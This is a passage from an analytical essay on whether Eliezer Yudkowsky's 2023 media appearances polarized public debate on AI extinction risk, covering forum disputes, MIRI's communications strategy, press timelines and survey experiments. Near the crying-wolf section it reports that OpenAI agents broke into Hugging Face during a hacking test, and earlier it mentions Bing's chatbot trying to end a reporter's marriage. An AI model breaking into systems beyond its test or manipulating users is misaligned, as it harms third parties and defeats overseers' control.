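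Later research supports him on this and suggests the effect is even rarer. The idea became famous through a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction grew more convinced that the weapons had existed. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. In a 2021 review, Nyhan concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the gain often fades or is undone by contrary messages from politicians and the media.

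So there is little reason to think that merely hearing the case that AI threatens extinction makes sceptics more sceptical. The experiments leave Herd's own mechanism open, because they tested factual corrections, not a speaker who seems to think his audience is stupid. But Nyhan's conclusion weakens the climate comparison, because if politicians and the media did most of the damage there, more courteous scientists might not have prevented it.

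Commenters under the post had other explanations. One pointed out that fossil fuel companies had paid to cast doubt on the evidence. Another, who had spent years reading a blog that exposed statistical errors in reconstructions of past climates, recalled that some scientists would not admit mistakes for fear of helping sceptics. This commenter favoured honesty even if it lowered support in opinion polls, along with extreme patience and not ridiculing people you hope to win over.

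One commenter proposed nearly the opposite theory, that the more people hear about AI safety, the more seriously they will take it, even when the coverage is meant to debunk it. Psychologists call this tendency to believe repeated claims the illusory truth effect. Herd agreed that exposure would help, but thought it would not be enough. He expected that if the public became frightened while most people in the field did not, governments would follow the experts and pass rules that looked strict but did little.

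### The word "obvious"

Herd's best example was a Yudkowsky tweet listing ten "obvious reasons" why advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The first three were that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not copy themselves and do not improve themselves. Herd thought the list was brilliant until he noticed the word "obvious", which he took to imply that anyone who disagreed was a moron. He thought Yudkowsky might respond to that implication by reasoning harder, but that most people would not.

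Another user wasn't sure what else Yudkowsky could have done. They argued that the tweet attacked nobody in particular, and that people who get more defensive at any refutation have already made up their minds. Herd answered that the word was typical of a general attitude, and that his friends outside the rationalist community tended to find Yudkowsky insufferable.

Yudkowsky could have dropped the word without weakening his argument, and Herd was right about that. But it's a very small insult for the theory to rely on so heavily. Herd himself admired the tweet at first, and he was looking for this sort of mistake. A better example was a critic in the same discussion who complained that Yudkowsky ridiculed the ability of researchers in neighbouring fields to contribute, and who also brought up the airstrikes. That critic did sound insulted, but was objecting to the policy as well.

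### A standing ovation in Vancouver

In the LessWrong thread on the TED talk, one commenter called it much better than any of Yudkowsky's other speaking appearances but "still terrible". The commenter had thought it was a TEDx talk, and perhaps the worst one they had seen. They said they loved Yudkowsky and worked in the field because of him, and they knew he had had only a few days to prepare. But they thought he was creating polarization that would be very difficult to undo, and that he should improve his skills rapidly "or step aside". They also said they had been afraid to post this on LessWrong.

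The critic was probably Herd. Someone posting under Herd's name told TinkerBird, a user who agreed that the movement needed better speakers, that he was writing a post about public relations. If Herd was the critic, the theory of polarization and the best-known complaint that Yudkowsky was causing it came from the same person, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm the theory.

Someone replied that the live audience had laughed uncomfortably but had also given Yudkowsky an enthusiastic standing ovation. This commenter guessed that people had found him genuine because he showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and did not seem to want status. The commenter compared him to the scientist in a film who warns of disaster, whom nobody expects to be a polished speaker. Polish might even have hurt, the commenter thought, because a skilful advocate of a respectable idea could have a hidden motive.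 The commenter suggested putting forward both unpolished experts and people who were good at publicity.

The critic called this an excellent point and withdrew part of the complaint. They said that condescension caused the polarization, and that this talk, unlike every other presentation they had seen from Yudkowsky, had not sounded condescending. They conceded that he might not need to become a better speaker. They still thought he came across as hostile in conversation, and suspected that a short format with coaching had solved the problem in the talk.

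This concession made the theory more precise. If condescension does the harm, long interviews with hosts who argue back are risky, and a short prepared talk should be fairly safe even if Yudkowsky delivers it badly. Nobody in the thread compared how viewers reacted to the two kinds of appearance.

The standing ovation is weak evidence that the talk persuaded people. An audience can applaud a speaker's courage without believing him, and people at a TED conference are not much like those who later watched the talk online. The ovation does count against the idea that Yudkowsky alienates every audience of strangers. MIRI recommended the talk to newcomers to the subject in a 2024 strategy update, though MIRI is his own organization.

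Others in the thread disagreed about whether polarization was bad. TinkerBird wanted to recruit charismatic political figures and thought a tangible villain would help, such as greedy corporations gambling with people's lives. Shankar Sivarajan replied that political figures had polarized climate change, then suggested polarizing AI safety on purpose. Sivarajan argued that if AI safety became part of a tribe's identity, its members would support it by reflex, which might delay the technology for long enough. The reply was that governments were unlikely to regulate AI while half of the experts called regulation a terrible idea, and that some companies might go faster just to spite the "irritating doomers".

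Gesild Muka thought that a warning that is too extreme gets its author grouped with people who fear UFOs, while a mild one gives nobody a reason to act. Muka suggested using focus groups to find out which parts of the message people didn't understand, one of the few proposals in the thread that could have produced evidence.

### "Do you have a control?"

One user had the opposite impression, that Yudkowsky was good at avoiding polarizing statements without compromising on his beliefs, whereas Geoffrey Hinton said things that clearly belonged to one political side. The user asked the critic, "Do you have a control to infer he's polarizing?" and suspected the effect was confounded.

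The critic explained that by polarization they did not mean party politics. Their evidence was that other commentators often brought up Yudkowsky's statements with apparent anger. They admitted that this might be because he was the loudest voice. But Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the late Stephen Hawking had also received serious press attention, and the critic had not heard angry people cite them. Those three spoke in more general and less strident terms, so the critic concluded that Yudkowsky was making a systematic mistake in how he communicated.

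The comparison was the right sort of answer, but it doesn't account for Yudkowsky's prominence. The critic was counting angry mentions, and a speaker who is mentioned more will get more of them even if he is no more annoying than others. If one mention in five is angry for every advocate, someone who sees fifty mentions of Yudkowsky will see about ten angry ones. If the same person sees five mentions of Hinton, there is about a one in three chance that none will be angry. The critic needed to know the share of mentions that were angry, but had only an impression of the number. They thought the difference was too large for Yudkowsky's prominence to explain, but gave no figures.

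Even a difference in shares would not show that Yudkowsky's manner was the cause. He also made a more extreme claim than the other three and had asked for a ban backed by airstrikes. Hinton is one of the most eminent researchers in AI, while Yudkowsky has no degree. Hawking died in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot or had reason to be angry about regulating one. A fair test would have different speakers make the same argument, or have Yudkowsky make it twice in different tones.

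Opponents also have reason to target the most prominent person, however he behaves. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complained that the AI safety community had no single text to answer. They say they turned to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares because he is "a central figure" in that community. If Yudkowsky had avoided the media in 2023, some of the anger might have gone to whoever took his place.

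The objector had the stronger argument, because the critic claimed to have seen Yudkowsky causing polarization. But the lack of a control does not show that the claim was false, and the user who thought Yudkowsky avoided polarizing people had no control either.

### Did rudeness change Yann LeCun?

Andrew Critch described a possible case of polarization in one person, Yann LeCun. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he wrote that he had once found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful and often agreed with them. Between roughly 2015 and 2020, it seemed to him that numerous AI safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. Critch now considered LeCun's public opinions on the risk much lower in quality, and thought that many of LeCun's opponents shared the blame. He regretted not speaking up sooner, and feared that the heads of AI companies would get the same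 treatment. Critch was himself pessimistic, putting humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%.

One commenter replied that Critch was giving LeCun far too much credit, and that other people's hostility did not excuse a senior scientist for repeating bad arguments after someone had pointed out the flaws. Another treated blame as a separate question from what to do next, and agreed with Critch that rudeness is a poor way to win anyone over. A third asked for typical or especially bad examples of the public rudeness. Critch's post had none, and he did not give any in reply.

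Critch names no offender and gives no examples, so nobody can check who was rude or whether LeCun noticed. The period he describes ended well before the Bankless interview, so even if he is right, the case doesn't show that the 2023 appearances alienated anyone. LeCun also had other reasons to dismiss the danger. He ran AI research at a company that was investing heavily in the technology, and in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, a drive that evolution gave to animals like us.

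LeCun was willing to talk to Stuart Russell but compared Yudkowsky's camp to creationists, which fits Critch's story somewhat better. Rudeness may have affected whom LeCun would debate and how patiently, but there is much less reason to think it determined what he believed.

### MIRI's case for bluntness

MIRI had considered the advice to be more diplomatic and rejected it. Gretta Duleba (2024), its communications manager, gave three reasons in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. First, other organizations were already taking the cautious approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version of their views. Second, audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, MIRI wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and she argued that they would never do so unless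 they understood that continuing it would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" and said it was probably making some mistakes. It did not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts, and did not think it had to. This is a large part of its disagreement with Herd, who thought policy would follow the experts. Angering machine learning researchers in order to reach legislators is tolerable if MIRI is right about how laws get made, but could make MIRI's plan fail if Herd is right.

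MIRI also said that it was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's personal fame and would like to invest heavily in another spokesperson, as his critics had been asking it to do for a year. But it gave his limited time and energy as the reason, and did not say that he put people off.

The fullest defence of blunt speech is MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which Soares wrote shortly before his book with Yudkowsky was published. He argued that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and widely shared concern if the speaker does.

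Soares described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they managed was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping humanity out in as little as three years. (The politician's sex is not important to the story, and Soares did not name him or her.)

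Soares also described how early readers responded to the book. He had asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. People he reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, were also far more receptive than he had expected. He acknowledged that most famous people he emailed without an introduction did not answer, and that most elected officials and people who worked in AI declined to comment.

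These endorsements show that a blunt message does not automatically repel serious people. They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's interviews, because the endorsers had read a finished book by two authors and had not watched him question a podcast host. Soares does not explain how he chose the seven, and people who dislike a book rarely agree to praise it. Some members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would yet do so in public, which suggests they still saw a risk in being associated with it.

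His other main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. A friend who helped write it concluded from the governor's veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz were still describing AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views. The friend later said that the endorsements were slightly changing their view of what people in Washington would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

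In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the user Buck credited the change in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI systems. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that the dinner came before some of the most striking advances. His reply is fair about those advances, but GPT-4 was already out by that summer, so his meetings can't be used to separate the effect of frank speech from that of better AI.

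One commenter, formerly skeptical of Soares's approach, had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, hoping that people who joined over other complaints would come to care about extinction. PauseAI got its material into "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, but nobody took it up. The commenter now wanted all messaging to lead with extinction. The episode shows that a milder message can fail completely, though PauseAI did not try the blunt one on the same artists.

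### Courage, contempt and certainty

Soares defended a kind of bluntness that Herd had not attacked. In a footnote he said that by courage he meant naming the real problem plainly, which a speaker can do politely, and he acknowledged that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Buck challenged his advice to present the danger as obvious. If a claim isn't obvious to your listeners, Buck wrote, they will wonder whether you think they are idiots. Herd had made the same complaint about the tweet two years earlier. Soares agreed that nobody should be condescending, and said he had mainly meant that people should not let disputes over whether the risk is 25% or 90% hide how reckless the situation is.

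The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to go much further and call people who build advanced AI evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the people Miller hoped to shame, replied that the tactic would not work on him. He added that the comparisons with Nazis in the argument did not make him want to talk to the people who made them. Critch could only infer that LeCun had reacted this way, but Barak was describing his own reaction. Barak also said that he took the risk very seriously and had preordered Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and there is no sign that the insults lowered his estimate of the danger.

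Yudkowsky would find it harder to change how certain he sounds than how rude he sounds, because he really is nearly certain. Herd, replying to another MIRI post about its communications, agreed that MIRI should move slowly to conserve its credibility. But he thought that saying "if we build it we all die" invited opponents to mock the speaker for claiming to know too much. He would rather say that experts disagree widely, that nobody knows whether alignment will work, and that building such a machine without knowing is reckless. He thought a 50% chance of death would alarm people enough.

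A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that "we're really not sure" is a bad thing to say if you are sure. The employee added that MIRI had never claimed to speak for all experts, and that its drafts in progress cited people with a lower p(doom). Herd said he was not asking anyone to lie, since reporting the range of expert opinion is as honest as reporting your own. He also conceded that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's tone, and that he had not seen Yudkowsky use a figure like 99.9% for some time.

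Herd's wording would give sceptics less to attack, and MIRI could use it truthfully, but it would make a weaker case for what MIRI wants. Someone who hears that experts are divided may reasonably ask for more research, and Herd noted that some people might accept a 50% chance of survival and "roll the dice". In a separate post, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, he worried that the two camps' confident claims would cancel each other out, because one has to tell the public that alignment is nearly hopeless and the other that it is achievable. They would still contradict each other if Yudkowsky were more polite.

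## Did journalists change how they wrote about AI risk, and was he the cause?

Press coverage is the easiest place to check whether Yudkowsky's appearances changed anything, because newspaper articles are dated. The first appearance, the Bankless interview, came out on 20 February 2023, so it can't have influenced articles published before then.

### Two lists of encouraging coverage

On 23 March 2023, six days before the TIME article, the LessWrong user Orpheus16 published *The Overton Window widens* for people who were nervous about saying in public that AI might overpower humanity. Orpheus16 argued that the belief was less strange than they feared, because major news outlets and famous people were now discussing it. Orpheus16 put the post together by searching for about an hour and asking some friends.

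It listed about a dozen articles and public statements, none of them by Yudkowsky or about him. In the *New York Times*, Ezra Klein had cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly permanent. TIME had run three pieces, including one arguing that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever. Vox had published two, and NBC had interviewed technology critics who wanted something like the nuclear test ban treaty. CNN's item was mostly about racism and sexism in AI. The list also included statements by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, whose warning dated from 2014.

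Yudkowsky did come up in the comments, where someone who knew a lot of entrepreneurs and investors said they were taking the danger seriously, and that since Bankless "Eliezer" was becoming "a first name-only character" among them. The commenter thought it helped that he wants faster progress in almost everything except AI and research that makes viruses more dangerous. This is one person's account of one social circle, but the link to Bankless is believable because the show is for investors.

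Other commenters did not welcome the coverage. One expected it to leave readers gloomier than the state of alignment research justified. Another had liked AI safety when it meant making systems safe and understandable, but stopped liking it when it seemed to become about fear and opposition to progress. "I hadn't appreciated the sheer darkness of the worldview," this commenter wrote. The comment doesn't mention Yudkowsky, so the message alone seems to have put the writer off.

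A post on both forums in early April was much more excited. Its author thought the attention of the past few days was the best thing that had happened to AI safety so far, and listed seven examples: Klein's column, the open letter, a CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, Yudkowsky's TIME article, his Fridman interview and a question at the White House. Yudkowsky was involved in three of the seven, after none of the dozen in March. But he wrote one of the three and was the guest in another, so only the White House question shows a reporter choosing to quote him. The author credited the open letter with most of the attention.

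The author also had the order slightly wrong, placing Hinton's interview after the letter. LessWrong's *Public Reactions to AI*, an index of posts on the subject, lists one about Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. That post is dated 28 March, the day before the letter came out.

The April post advised people working on AI safety to accept every media invitation and worry less about choosing their words. A LessWrong reader objected that attention had not helped every cause, since global warming became a partisan issue, and that hostile reporters can make an outsider look ridiculous. The same reader cited the TIME article as a good example of how to speak, because Yudkowsky had sounded the way he always does. Readers who had spent that week arguing over the article's mention of airstrikes might have disagreed with that choice.

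### The question at the White House

On 30 March, the day after the TIME article, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI at the daily White House press briefing (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He began with the open letter. He said a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had dealt with many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and that "a comprehensive process" was under way.

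Doocy then said that "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" believed that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre and the room laughed, and she told him his delivery was "quite something". Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She referred him to the process again. He asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously. After more laughter, she moved on with "Thank you for the drama." The next reporter introduced a question about an American journalist held in Russia as "a little more serious topic".

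Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process five times and announced nothing. Her answer relied on a five-month-old document, so the exchange is not evidence that Yudkowsky had changed policy.

The exchange isn't a very good test of Yudkowsky's argument either. Doocy left out Yudkowsky's name and his qualification that extinction was the "most likely" result. The question about self-awareness made the worry sound like science fiction, although Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a conscious machine. Since Doocy asked about the letter first, AI would probably have come up that day even if TIME had never published Yudkowsky. His article added the talk of extinction, which drew the laughter.

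Of three articles about the exchange, only Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* gave Yudkowsky's argument. It named him and quoted his sentence in full, with its conditions. Asher (2023), in the London *Independent*, put the laugh in the headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse".

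Forum readers also disagreed about how the exchange had gone. In the EA Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts make light of a comet about to hit the Earth. The April post's author thought the answer was vague but serious, and concluded that the president had "in all likelihood" heard of AI safety. A press secretary's reply to a surprise question doesn't show that he had, though it may be true.

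In the LessWrong thread *Widening Overton Window*, readers discussed how to use the attention while it lasted. One remembered the first months of Covid-19, when people argued fairly sensibly about the virus before the subject became political, and hoped for a similar period for AI. Another expected the debate to become a tribal fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up, and expected AI companies to become less willing to listen to safety researchers.

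Another participant judged the open letter and Yudkowsky separately. In the same comment, this critic supported regulation and appreciated the letter, but called Yudkowsky's worry about runaway intelligence "an ungrounded distraction" from the harm that AI was already doing. The critic thought Yudkowsky had no coherent account of how an algorithm could come to pursue goals of its own. Someone answered that ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, was looking for similar dangers in later models. The critic approved of the testing, but compared those dangers to the unpredictable behaviour of self-driving cars.

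The laughter also annoyed an AI optimist. In RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), a writer who covers the technology disagreed with Yudkowsky but "saw nothing to chuckle at", because warnings as dire as his might persuade people to halt something useful.

### What came before and what came after

The dates rule out some explanations. The table lists the main events of those months and the most that Yudkowsky's appearances could have contributed to each.

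| Date | Event | Possible contribution of his appearances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None |
| 16 February 2023 | *The New York Times* publishes Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot | None |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | None |
| By 23 March | Klein, Vox, NBC and Gates discuss AI risk | Only through Bankless |
| By 28 March | Hinton says extinction is "not inconceivable" | Only through Bankless |
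| 29 March | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publicizes its open letter | None from the TIME article, which answers it |
| 30 March | Doocy's question at the White House | The quotation about extinction |
| 1 May | News breaks that Hinton has left Google and is warning about AI | Possible |
| 16 May | A Senate committee questions Sam Altman | Possible |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction | Possible |

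Roose's article about the Bing chatbot trying to break up his marriage did more than any podcast to change the tone of the coverage, according to *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). The paper attacks Yudkowsky and other writers for spreading panic, but it dates the turning point to Roose's article, which came out four days before the Bankless interview. Before the article, the paper says, newspapers worried about copyright and about students cheating. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the article one of the most-read stories in the history of *The New York Times*.

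Extinction headlines were even older. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors cite one from the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, which warned in January 2023 that "evil" robots could wipe out humanity. In the LessWrong thread on the TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter claimed that no world leader had known the debate existed until that week. A reply listed press coverage of Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, Gates in 2015 and Henry Kissinger in 2018. Another commenter welcomed the article but had already noticed a change "in the past few weeks" in what people could say.

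Yudkowsky's part in the events of May is harder to judge. By then he had been on several large podcasts and in TIME, and he may have made it easier for others to speak. But Hinton had given his own reason in March. He said he had thought until recently that general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be 20 years or less. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who did not need to hear the argument from Yudkowsky. Reporters who wanted a respectable source for it could now quote any of them.

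LessWrong's index gives a rough idea of how much else was happening. Of its 49 posts, mostly from 2023, four have Yudkowsky in the title. The rest are about other people, such as Hinton, Gates and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, or about surveys, hearings and governments. Users choose which posts go into the index, so it doesn't measure press coverage, but LessWrong would probably give him too much space rather than too little.

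All this concerns Yudkowsky's 2023 appearances, not his whole career. Some of the people journalists quoted in March 2023 may have first encountered the idea of AI risk through his earlier writing, though it is impossible to tell from the dates how many. A critic could fully accept that earlier influence and still think he should have stayed off podcasts.

Yudkowsky did prompt some articles. In April 2023 the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld ran a column titled *The aliens have landed, and we created them*. The columnist opened with Yudkowsky's TIME article, writing that it was not every day one read "a prediction of doom as arresting". He assured readers that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra" and pointed to his institute. Without the TIME article, the column would have begun differently and might not have been written.

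### From "an expert" to "doomers"

The dispute turned up too few articles to establish a trend across the press, but they show a range of treatment. In the spring of 2023, established outlets often reported that serious people saw extinction as a risk. Klein relied on a survey of experts rather than on any one person's warnings. Vox used "AI doom" as a plain name for the outcome to avoid. Reporters who wrote about Yudkowsky's own proposals treated him more harshly. Vice's headline of 31 March, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", took his least popular sentence out of context.

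TIME went furthest in covering the subject. It followed Yudkowsky's article with one in April by Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and then with a June cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". This sequence is weak evidence that Yudkowsky got TIME interested, because the magazine already had three pieces on the March list, and an editor who asks someone like him for an article is already interested in the subject.

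By September TIME had put Yudkowsky on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, though its profile presented his view as extreme. The profile reported his 99% estimate that AI would wipe out humanity and described a "media blitz" that included a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. According to the profile, Yudkowsky had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" when he went on Bankless, and he "doubled down" because people listened.

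Klein's coverage is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. He covered the risk without Yudkowsky in March 2023 and gave him a whole episode in October 2025, and he took extinction seriously both times. Yudkowsky had clearly become a guest a mainstream host would book, but by then he also had a new book out, and publishers arrange interviews for authors.

Weiss-Blatt applied the word "doomer" to the whole group as early as 14 April 2023, in "The AI Doomers' Playbook", an article on the technology site Techdirt. Some Bankless listeners had already complained of "Doomerism" in February, after hearing only Yudkowsky. "Cult" appears more in personal accounts, such as that of the brother who found Yudkowsky's circle "culty", than in these news stories. Finding out whether either word became more common because of him would require searching whole newspaper archives.

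*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the AI risks that news outlets reported in several countries, though it did not examine Yudkowsky's influence. The most common category was social, economic and environmental harm. In the United States, outlets on the right focused most on criminals and other malicious users, while those on the left stressed social and environmental harm. Neither side focused mainly on runaway AI, so if Yudkowsky had come to dominate the subject in 2023, as some of his critics feared, he no longer did.

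### "The AI Technopanic"

Those figures also cast doubt on a central claim of the technopanic paper, that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks get too little. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues wrote in May 2024, when memories of the cover stories were fresher, and they give examples of alarming articles rather than a count. The Abundance Institute, which employs Barkley, published the paper. The paper argues that frightening language leads politicians to pass rules that stop useful inventions, but it accepts that AI can do real harm and that many critics discuss it calmly.

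Yudkowsky is the paper's first example of "extreme rhetoric". The paper quotes his list of prohibitions, including the airstrike, and his sentence about accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange. A footnote says he puts the chance of human survival at zero, citing an essay he published on April Fools' Day in 2022 and a MIRI employee's assurance that it was not a joke. TIME's profile puts his estimate of the chance of extinction at 99%. The quotations from the TIME article are long and accurate, and they make him look alarming without much distortion.

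The rest of the list is more worrying for people who feared guilt by association. It includes Tegmark, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Harari and the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan. The paper says that all the essays it quotes have two things in common, and it describes the first in words borrowed from Vice's article about Yudkowsky, which accused him of "inventing a monster" and demanding that world leaders fear it too. Applying a reporter's criticism of Yudkowsky to everyone on the list is the clearest case in the dispute of criticism spreading from him to other people.

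It is less clear that Yudkowsky did them much damage. Thierer had written about "technopanics" in a law journal in 2013, and he and his co-authors would very likely have used the idea again in 2024 without Yudkowsky. Their list also includes Michael Cuenco, an editor who called for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, named after the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The paper would have read much the same with Cuenco at the top of the list instead. But it would have lost its best quotation about bombing, which a reader in a legislator's office might remember longer than the argument.

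### Crying wolf

In June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement, an EA Forum writer suggested that the publicity might have been "too successful too soon". The writer guessed that AI capable of killing everyone was 15 to 40 years away. If so, by 2028 people would have had years of benefits from AI, along with its ordinary harms, and no catastrophe. "That whole 2023 furore" would look silly, and the politicians who had taken it up would be embarrassed. They would then be hardest to persuade just as the real danger arrived.

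The writer advised people to admit that nobody knows the date and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present-day harms, because those researchers would probably look right in five years. The writer didn't say that anyone had been wrong to speak. One commenter replied that if powerful AI were still twenty years off, AI would be doing impressive things in the meantime and nobody would think the worry foolish. The writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter was not persuaded, and expected useful, well-behaved systems to make the danger look imaginary to everyone who wasn't thinking hard about it.

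Dwarkesh Patel had raised the same worry with Yudkowsky in April, asking why not wait for GPT-6 if the public could be roused only once. Yudkowsky answered that nobody was calling current systems dangerous, and that people seemed able to see the problem now. He thought trying to time public support was too clever.

Late in 2024 Kevin Roose, the reporter from the Bing story, said at a conference that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". An EA Forum writer checked the TIME article, the open letter and the one-sentence statement for failed predictions, but found no date in any of them. The writer then asked Twitter users for any specific forecast of catastrophe that had proved false. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and nobody offered a forecast that met the writer's standard, which the writer admitted was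 high. The writer also conceded that Yudkowsky invites the charge by saying that disaster could come at almost any point, and said his refusal to give a date was either to his credit or "a ginormous cop-out".

This defence is sound as far as it goes, but people can take a warning for a false alarm even if it made no false prediction. A viewer who heard in 2023 that everyone was going to die, and who has been using a chatbot happily ever since, won't check whether the speaker named a year. The writer who raised the worry had noticed that colleagues outside the field came away from the coverage thinking the danger was close.

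Later events partly tested this worry. GPT-6, which Patel had proposed waiting for, began to reach customers in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Three and a half years without a catastrophe had not made AI risk an embarrassing subject for the people who build the most powerful systems. They also had more recent reasons for concern than Yudkowsky's podcast appearances. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR. These events do not show that his warnings hastened or delayed the change.

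The worry, however, was mostly about how politicians and the public would react if AI advanced slowly. AI has advanced faster than that, so the worry hasn't been tested under those conditions, and 2028 is still more than a year away. Some powerful people were unmoved by the warnings. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. He may have been tired of hearing about doom, but a president who wants his country to lead in AI could have said the same without hearing any warnings.

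## What surveys and experiments measured

Press archives can show when coverage changed, but not whether readers changed their minds. A commenter on Seth Herd's post about polarization listed people who had warned the public about AI, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky, and suggested using surveys to measure how well each had done. The commenter's own group, the Existential Risk Observatory, had already started doing this.

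### The first Observatory study

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds people to take surveys. They answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video. Fifty people saw each of the ten articles and videos.

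Participants listed events that might cause human extinction in the next century, starting with the most likely. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as increased if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. Awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. Participants also estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within the century, which is close to a p(doom). The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

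None of the ten items was by or about Yudkowsky. The three videos featured Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Hawking's warnings. The seven articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, *The Washington Post* and two Dutch newspapers. Georgiadis collected the answers in December 2022, before Yudkowsky's first media appearance of 2023.

Commenters on the EA Forum discussed whether the speaker mattered. Geoffrey Miller thought the CNN video had done especially well because people regard Hawking as a genius and don't find him politically divisive. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. He suspected that Barrat was simply a very good speaker. Both explanations are possible, because the items differed in speaker, argument, length and format.

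Vasco Grilo commented that the awareness measure treats someone who became less worried the same as someone who didn't change. Otto replied that the full paper also reported average changes, which do reflect decreases in worry. In another comment, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The study also had no control group, which would have answered the same questions twice but read about something else in between. Someone who has just read a warning about AI can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A control group would not completely remove the pressure to say it, but it would show how much answers change when people answer twice. Georgiadis did not check whether the change lasted, though Otto cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last.

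On LessWrong, a reader of *Paper Summary* objected that success should not mean giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out." Another reader assumed that most people already knew the idea from films about robots. The reply was that more than 90% of participants had not mentioned AI or robots when asked what might cause extinction. So the first task with most of these people was to get them to think of AI as a possible cause.

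### Fifty people read the TIME article

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran the survey again with 350 Americans and seven new items, including Yudkowsky's TIME article. It also asked participants to rate their concern about the risk from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME | 11 | 1.3 |
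| Stuart Russell on CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| Gary Marcus on CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, "How to stop AI going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
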